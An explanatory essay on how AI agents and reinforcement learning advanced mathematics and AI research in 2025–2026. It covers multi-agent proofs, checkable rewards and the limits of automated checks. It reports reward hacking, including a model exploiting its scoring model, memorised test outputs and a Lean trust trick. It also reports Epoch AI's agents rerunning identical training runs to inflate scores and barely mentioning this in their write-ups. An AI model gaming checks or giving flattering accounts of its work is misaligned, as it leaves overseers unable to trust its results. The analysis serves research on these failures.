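Test (b) is whether the group would also beat one agent with the same compute. Running that test directly would take 41 years. A more practical comparison would run 10,000 agents with the same total number of tokens but no contact between them, and check any proofs in Lean. If isolated agents kept failing where connected groups succeeded, the exchange of ideas would explain the difference. OpenAI describes no such run. Connected agents would probably do better, because the successful group built on the Euler solution and on other groups' ideas, much as an evolutionary search builds on its best programs.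 But one agent could also solve Euler first and then use the solution, so this advantage comes from doing things in a good order and doesn't require 10,000 agents.

The run cannot pass test (c) because the agents were copies of the same model. One agent with enough storage could do each copy's work in turn and switch to the newer model at the same point.

### Hundreds of results from one agent each

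A month later, OpenAI released much more mathematics, produced by far smaller efforts. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) describes the October 6 collection as 722 manuscripts in 372 sets. A set can include a main result, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. OpenAI says that one agent, given one prompt, produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

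OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute for a result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but does not say how long the agent took by the clock. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens, at a cost of $100 to $1,000. They point out that this rules out groups of 10,000 agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the Navier–Stokes run cost several million dollars, which would be thousands of times the cost of a typical October result.

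Some of these results answer questions that researchers had spent careers on. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answer a standard method gives is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast method. Another result shows that a computer with very little memory gains nothing essential from making random choices. A third is a method for multiplying very large numbers that breaks a speed barrier from the 1960s, though by too little to be useful in practice.

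Leech and colleagues count solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models ranked as most important. Important open problems are therefore probably not generally too hard for one agent.

The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those attempted. Another 27% solve special cases. By October 10, about 42% had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

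Counting failed attempts, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for each result it obtained, if an unsuccessful attempt took as much compute as a successful one. Someone who wants to solve one particular problem can't rely on this average, because a single attempt at it will most likely fail.

One result, about the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure. The function's zeros (the places where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter here lie in a vertical strip where one coordinate, the real part, runs from 0 to 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all have a real part of 1/2, which puts them on the strip's center line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along each edge, which gets narrower farther up and down the strip. The new 199-page proof excludes all zeros in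 the strip with a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

OpenAI says that its standard procedure did not produce this proof, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute. If OpenAI included the proof in the average, it took at most about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, the total for all 372 results. By the conversion above, that is at most about 7 billion tokens, or one eighteenth of the Navier–Stokes total, so even this proof may have needed much less than the September run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI.

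"One agent and one prompt" may also understate how much the results depend on each other. The release includes a proof that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release. Either one agent proved all three, or a person or program passed results from one agent to another. In the second case, the agents were a loose group that worked separately but built on each other's finished theorems.

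A group could still solve the same problems faster, but it could not pass test (c) on any problem that one agent solved. To pass test (b), the group would have to solve those problems more reliably or with fewer tokens than the one agent.

### Why October does not settle the question for September

The model changed between the two sets of results, which is one reason they do not show that the 10,000 agents were unnecessary or that one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes in an afternoon. In early September the model was still in training and improving, and the October papers that Aaronson and Leech and colleagues discuss are dated September 23 or later. Some weeks of further training can greatly reduce the number of attempts a problem needs. If the chance of success on one attempt rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the expected number of attempts falls from about 10,000 to about ten.

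The problems also differ. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and nearly all of those successes came from one agent. They provide little evidence about the other 3,600, where a group would have the most to add. Navier–Stokes may have been as easy as the typical October success or as hard as the typical failure.

Each agent in the September Navier–Stokes run wrote about 13 million tokens, which is within the estimated range for a whole October result. In that sense, the run was like 10,000 October attempts at the same problem, with messages between them. If failures used as many tokens as successes, the 4,000 October attempts used between 4 and 80 billion tokens in total, so OpenAI probably used more tokens on Navier–Stokes than on the standard attempts at all the October problems.

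Repeated attempts alone may have been enough to solve Navier–Stokes. If an isolated agent had a 1 in 14,000 chance of solving it with 13 million tokens, ten thousand isolated agents would have about an even chance of at least one success. Even if OpenAI had tried a hundred single agents and all of them had failed, that would not have shown that the agents needed to cooperate.

Repeated attempts would have been hard to check, though. Lean can check a proof only after someone has written it in Lean, which took 17 hours for the successful one. Searching thousands of long, plausible arguments would have required a quicker way to reject the wrong ones. Agents in a group can help by criticising each other's work as it develops, though a single agent can also review its own.

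Two experiments would give much better evidence of what large groups add. OpenAI could give Navier–Stokes to many separate agents running on the October model, without the September proof or anything that discusses it. It could also give a sample of the 3,600 unsolved problems to groups and to isolated agents with equal budgets. Neither of its two announcements reports such a test. Until someone runs one, the October results are good evidence that a better model can solve many hard problems without a large group, but they don't show whether the September model needed one for Navier–Stokes.

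### Sixty subagents and the zeta function

Anthropic used a smaller group on the zeta function in the summer of 2026, before either of OpenAI's announcements. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs).

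They made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line that Riemann predicted. Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by several mathematicians, who had found a way to use certain techniques from the 1970s without assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

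The subagents ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. They made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work. When Claude had its result, it told subagents to look for counterexamples, to prove the result again from scratch, and to search 54 papers in case someone had already found it. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

Claude and its subagents wrote only 31 million tokens across the two sessions, slightly more than the combined output of two Navier–Stokes agents. For each case, the table gives the time one agent would need to write the same number of tokens at 100 a second. The Euler figure assumes the Euler agents wrote as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents, and the October figure uses the estimate by Leech and colleagues.

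| Result | Agents | Tokens written | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 130 billion | 41 years |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | About 0.7 billion | 3 months |
| Zeros on Riemann's line | About 60 subagents | 31 million | Under 4 days |
| Average October result | One | 1 to 20 million | 3 hours to 2 days |

One agent could have written everything in the zeta-function project in less than four days, so the 60 subagents can't have saved much writing time. They may have saved more time on the numerical checks, which can run in parallel. The main advantage of using a group was probably that each subagent worked with a short, separate context, and that a referee had not already spent hours trying to make the proof work.

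A single agent can copy some of that. The record Anthropic published of one subagent shows that it did its visible thinking in files, with separate documents for its notes and the proof. An agent working alone could keep such files for each approach, clear its memory, and then review its own proof without remembering having written it. This makes the project a better candidate for an equal-compute test than Navier–Stokes. Giving one agent 31 million tokens and seeing whether it finds the same bound would take days rather than decades.

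The contrast between Claude's two sessions is not such a test, because the second attempt involved many subagents, went deeper, and followed a failure and a good deal of encouragement. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get over its initial doubt that it could make progress. Any of these differences, or luck, might explain why the second attempt succeeded. The project shows that a group of this size was enough for the result, but it doesn't establish (b), and (c) fails for the same reason as before, since the subagents were all Claude.

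## Why mathematics and programming give the fastest feedback

A group of agents can find a proof only if its members have some chance of making progress, and until recently no model had much chance on a famous open problem. Much of the improvement came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring, so a model can practise millions of times without anyone reading its work.

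### How a model learns from its own attempts

Training starts from a *base model*, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. Developers give it a question with a known answer, such as a competition problem, and have it write several solutions. The solutions differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. Then the cycle repeats with new questions.

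A right answer to a question that the model nearly always gets right should change it less than a rare success. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm for such training according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), handles this by comparing each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

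where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt scores $(1-0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one scores $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The table gives the scores for other results.

| Right attempts out of eight | Score of a right attempt | Score of a wrong attempt |
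|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None |

If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens mostly on the hardest questions, where the model has most to learn. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000, a group of eight attempts includes a success less than 1% of the time. A much larger group would include a success far more often, so running many copies at once can help during training as well as afterwards.

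### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a base model without first showing it any worked solutions to imitate. It rewarded the model for right answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million attempts.

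During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its solutions also became much longer because it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either behavior, but the model got more answers right when it did these things. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution, so DeepSeek added written examples and further training to produce the released model, DeepSeek-R1.

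The same project made much less progress where checking was harder. Tests of large software projects took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at software engineering than the model it started from. For general requests with no exact answer, DeepSeek had another model score the replies. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage of training, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the scoring model's flaws.

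### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned inside Lean, a proof checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works on a statement one step at a time. AlphaProof reads what remains to be proved and proposes a step, and Lean either rejects the step or returns an updated list of goals. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, which favours short proofs. A search program explores several possible steps at each stage and follows the most promising ones.

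Before this training, the model learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. Few practice problems existed in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. Even a translation that had little to do with the original was useful practice, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

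At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. It spent those days training further on variations of the problem. On past olympiad problems, it solved 33% with two minutes of search on one chip, 44% with 12 hours, and 58% with 500 chip-days of this extra training per problem.

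Two years later, developers no longer needed a specialised prover for such work. The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean were copies of a general language model. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *FLT*, a 2026 post on his blog Xena, that the theorem was the last one without a finished formal proof on a 20-year-old list of 100 that people use to measure progress in formalization.

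### What mathematics and code have in common

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), said that this kind of practice requires a model to be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Mathematics and programming meet all three requirements, and they also have a large written record and a large supply of problems. These advantages help in different ways, and other fields often have only some of them.

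The written record matters most at the start, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests this with problems that combine four operations on a string of text, such as rotating it or changing its letters. A model trained with reinforcement learning from the start stayed below 3% accuracy. Another model first learned from worked examples, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the total token budget. People have published so much mathematics and code that language models begin with some chance of success on many problems.

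A program also needs problems to practise on. In a board game, two copies of it can play each other and produce an endless supply of new positions. Mathematics has no starting position from which to generate problems this way, so AlphaProof needed 80 million statements. But a program can make new exercises from existing ones by changing the numbers, adding a condition or taking a special case, without any new measurements of the world.

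Quick checks matter because training proceeds in rounds, and each round starts with the model produced by the one before. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, so its 5.3 million attempts took about 650 rounds. If each check took ten minutes and all the checks in a round ran at once, the waiting would add four and a half days, and more agents could not shorten it. If each check took a day, the waiting would add nearly two years, and if each took a month, 54 years.

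Restarting also takes almost no time or effort. Lean can save and restore the state of a proof, so AlphaProof could try one step, return to the same point and try another. A programmer can likewise rerun a faulty program on a fresh copy of the data, whereas a chemist who adds the wrong reagent has to prepare a new sample.

Finally, extra copies require only compute. Running 8,192 physical experiments at once would require 8,192 sets of equipment, plus people to set them up and repair them.

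### The verifier's rule

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He later renamed this law the verifier's rule. He listed five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of work.

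| Condition | Lean proof | Program with unit tests | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Mostly | Only in part |
| Checks take seconds | Usually, though very long proofs take longer | Usually, though large projects can take hours | Only if a model does the grading |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only if a model does the grading |
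| Check tracks quality | Almost perfectly for correctness, not for clarity or interest | As well as the tests cover the task | Loosely |
| Solutions can be ranked | No | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Yes, but graders differ |

Lean proofs don't meet the last condition, a graded measure of success, because Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. Jason Wei answers that averaging many passes and failures gives a graded measure. That works for comparing models across a thousand problems, but it doesn't help a model that fails every attempt at one problem. AlphaProof dealt with this by practising on easier variations of the problem.

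An essay is harder to train on because a model can write ten pages of claims in a minute that a person may need a day to check. Jason Wei's more extreme example is a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. But he also argues that people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing, for example, an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. A task's place in the table therefore depends partly on how much of this preparation someone has done.

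His main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and that these are easy to check. But he observes that a benchmark has to be easy to check to become popular. His sample therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks, which would best test the rule.

Easy checking alone is also not enough. A computer can check guesses at a random 20-character password instantly and exactly, millions of times over, but practice won't help a model guess it. Almost every attempt fails, and a failure gives no hint about where to look next. Mathematical problems, however, share methods, so success on one can raise the chance of success on another.

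### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models answer correctly more often on checkable tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the base model could not. If it only improves reliability, a developer could get the same results by running more copies of the base model and checking their answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives evidence for that view by comparing models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On competition mathematics, the base model could solve nearly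 every problem that the trained model could. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Training raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that base models often reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, training helped at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also showed why rewarding answers can improve reasoning, even though the program checks only the answer. If sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of attempts use sound reasoning, the average reward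 is 0.41. The average reward for sound attempts is then about 1.0 standard deviation above that figure, and for faulty ones about 0.4 below it.

This reply explains only part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, and its mistakes could affect the result. In the original study, researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 hard but solvable school-level problems and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

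Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that greater reliability on small steps can amount to a new ability on long problems. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes all five steps of a problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the rates on the individual steps. Some individual skills got worse because the training improved the average at their expense.

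In their five-step example, the untrained model would still succeed about once in 400 attempts, so training doesn't add a new ability in the strict sense. But the gap between the two models grows quickly with the number of steps. For 20 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 1 in 29 billion to 1 in 1,250. Ten thousand copies of the untrained model would need nearly three million attempts each to expect one success, while a single copy of the trained model would need about 1,250. This assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody checks them along the way, but it shows why training can achieve what adding more copies can't in practice.

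Part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the practice problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The base models had learned from problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning did not increase the share of these problems that the models could solve within 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had seen, increased the share of harder problems they could solve by up to 42 percentage points. There was no such gain when the practice problems were too hard.

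With a little outside help, a model can learn to solve harder problems. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and showed it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had slightly lowered it.

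Researchers have had both successes and failures in teaching models to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if they had first seen examples of chains of two. Without those examples they did not improve, even though they could solve each problem separately.

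Most of these results fit a simple account in which reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, and each improvement brings slightly harder problems within reach. But the experiments all used small or medium-sized models and much less training than the leading developers use, so they can't show how far the process goes when a developer repeats it for months with ever harder problems.

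### Where the checks fail

An automatic check can accept work that its designer would reject. For example, if a sorting program is tested on three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one will pass without being able to sort anything. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because each reward for the trick makes the model more likely to use it again. Guo and colleagues avoided learned scoring models for mathematics and code for this reason. Zhang and colleagues reduced such cheating by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, but their artificial problems came with a complete record of the right steps, which real problems rarely have.

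In Lean, the usual weak point is the statement being proved. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The claim that $a-b=0$ only when $a=b$ is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for these numbers. A translator who overlooks this can turn a true theorem into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. Mistranslations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but they would have mattered at the olympiad, so experts translated those problems by hand. Faulty definitions cause the same problem, as they did in the textbook project.

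The proof checker can also have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a few lines of code that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running faster compiled code. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two methods gave different results. When the requested part began at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

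The false proof used a command that tells Lean to trust compiled code, and did not exploit a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, or assumption, which anyone would have seen by listing the proof's axioms. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of the theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not use this trick. Lean's developers fixed part of the bug within about three hours and the rest within five days. Still, a training system that rewarded every proof Lean accepted, without checking the axioms, could have trained a model to use the trick on every problem.

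Proofs about software have a similar gap. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes feeding unusual inputs to a file-compression program that had a Lean proof of correctness. The inputs exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the program needs to run but that the proof did not cover.

A correct proof may also be too long for anyone to read. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 18 years to read the 13 million lines. A mathematician can still trust the result after checking the statement, the definitions and the axioms, and other agents can build on it. People can learn the ideas behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from a 1995 exposition that, according to Buzzard, the agents followed. A new theorem might have no such exposition. Training on Lean's feedback alone rewards a model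 for correctness, not for explaining its ideas clearly.

### An olympiad medal without a proof checker

Exact checks may be less necessary than these examples suggest. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that the model worked under the students' time limits, without Lean, the internet or any other tools. It solved five of the six problems and declined to answer the last.

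The team's members, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they had avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would also work on tasks nobody can state formally. Wei said progress on hard-to-verify tasks had persuaded them to continue. Brown said the system also ran agents in parallel, but gave no details.

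The result is good evidence that a model can learn to write proofs without a proof checker. It is weaker evidence about work where people disagree over what is good. Three former olympiad medalists graded each proof and agreed on every verdict. Alex Wei told Scientific American that mathematics had been a good testing ground partly because people agree about proofs more easily than about poetry. Olympiad mathematics lacked a quick and exact check, but it had the other main advantages, including a large written record and attempts that can be restarted without penalty and copied easily.

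An imperfect grader can still be useful in training. By the arithmetic that Wen and colleagues used for reasoning, a grader that accepts 90% of sound proofs and 20% of faulty ones will favour sound proofs on average. But long training may also teach a model to write the faulty proofs that the grader accepts. The OpenAI team described its methods only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how it dealt with this problem.

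Ordinary-language proofs and exact checks have since worked well together. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alex Wei called the Millennium Prize Problems "still very far away". A little over a year later, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, and another model then translated the proof into Lean and checked it.

Feedback can be slow even in mathematics when the attempts take a long time. Brown pointed out that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours, however quickly someone can grade the result. Alex Wei thought the physics olympiad would be harder for a model than the mathematical one, because contestants have to carry out an experiment.

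## Computer work that has no quick test

People do much office, research and creative work entirely on a computer, yet they learn slowly, or only vaguely, whether they did it well. A lawyer drafting a contract, for example, reads documents and writes a new one, which a language model can also do. But she can't run the contract to see whether it works. If a clause is ambiguous, she may find out in a dispute five years later, or never.

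If AI lags in computer work that has no quick test, a shortage of bodies or machines can't be the reason. Sara Hooker named two advantages of mathematics and code, that they exist in written form and that they are easy to test. Law helps separate the two because it has an enormous written record but no quick test. If the written record were enough, models should have advanced about as far in law as in programming.

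### Practice and the real job

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that although lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI models, the models don't seem close to transforming those professions as they are transforming programming and mathematics. He explains this with the sim-to-real gap, a robotics term for the loss of performance when a robot takes a skill from simulation into the real world.

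Lee starts from the claim that developers can train a model to superhuman performance at any task they can reproduce in a practice environment. The rules of Go are the same in practice as in a match, so a program could surpass human players by playing millions of games against itself. A programming language also behaves the same way in training and at work, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that Lean has verified. But almost every white-collar job involves other people and the wider world, which Lee considers nearly impossible to simulate.

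Suppose a model practises selling software to customers played by another model. The simulated customer answers at once, has no colleagues who dislike the product, and never has its budget cut. The model gets better at persuading this customer, but its practice scores don't measure how well it would sell to a real one. The company can learn that only from real sales, which take months and depend on much besides the sales pitch. For such reasons, Lee doesn't expect the massive disruption in other professions that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

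Internal figures from two AI companies give his view some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models should manage, judging by their benchmark scores, with the length they managed in real work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. However, the benchmark estimate is extrapolated from general test scores, so some of the gap may come from the method.

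Lee's argument is a better reason to expect slow progress, with more of the learning coming from real cases, than to expect a permanent limit on what models can learn. A practice environment can be useful without copying the whole job. Law students practise on invented cases and sales trainees practise on each other, and both learn the rest at work.

### How much of AI research has a definite test

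Later in November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library verified the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign more often than any other problem. Until it was proved, Yudkowsky added, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

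Lee and Yudkowsky both expect rapid progress wherever a good test exists, but they disagree about what follows from that progress. If AI can improve AI through testable steps, the improved models may also become better lawyers, without anyone having to simulate a courtroom. Whether this happens depends largely on how much of AI research has a definite test.

Some AI research does have a quick test, because a developer can measure how fast a model trains and how well it then performs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, for example in training small language models. In an experiment of this kind by the company Prime Intellect, stronger models chose better experiments and ran them more carefully, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

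Such work may already matter a good deal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration.

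But research also includes choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it, and recognizing when to start again. Even in the Riemann proof, a human did some of this. Alpöge wrote that he had been working on combining two ideas and that he guided the project to the right setting, after which Claude far outpaced him.

### Research with a score and without one

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can invent a training method. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method for further training a model by developing a new one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent's model had seen the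 paper that introduced this method.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's much slower training and leaving out gains that broke the terms of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups suggested more success than this. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The records show both models recognized that repeating runs would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not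 mention them.

Newer models, which had probably read about the human method during training, did better but still didn't match it. They had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. This is some evidence against a simple version of Yudkowsky's claim, because the task had a numerical score. But each attempt required a training run, so the agents could make far fewer attempts than at a short proof, and chance affected every score. The test also covered only one invention, so it leaves out much of AI research.

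Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of chatbot personas. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a scale of one to six. They gave the personas paper a two and the other a one, both clear rejections.

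The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents lacked judgment. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals inside a model that no useful signal existed.

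The exact scores may be unreliable because only two papers were graded, by people who knew that an AI had written them and who had already found their own answers. The general failure is more convincing because GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports similar results from a larger test, in which five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges that required agents to devise their own experiments and measures.

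The two studies had different findings on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Epoch AI's agents may have behaved differently because they were trying to raise a number, and repeating a run could help them do that, while the other agents only had to satisfy reviewers. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and tasks.

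### Paid projects that people have to judge

Models have improved much faster at freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. People judged whether each result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

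A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only where a computer can check their work, since no automatic test can settle whether an animation is as good as a professional's. But the index measures a favourable part of office work, because a client has already written down what they want and the agent delivers files that someone can inspect. Lee's argument applies more to the rest of a freelancer's job, such as finding the client and discovering that the written request isn't what the client needs.

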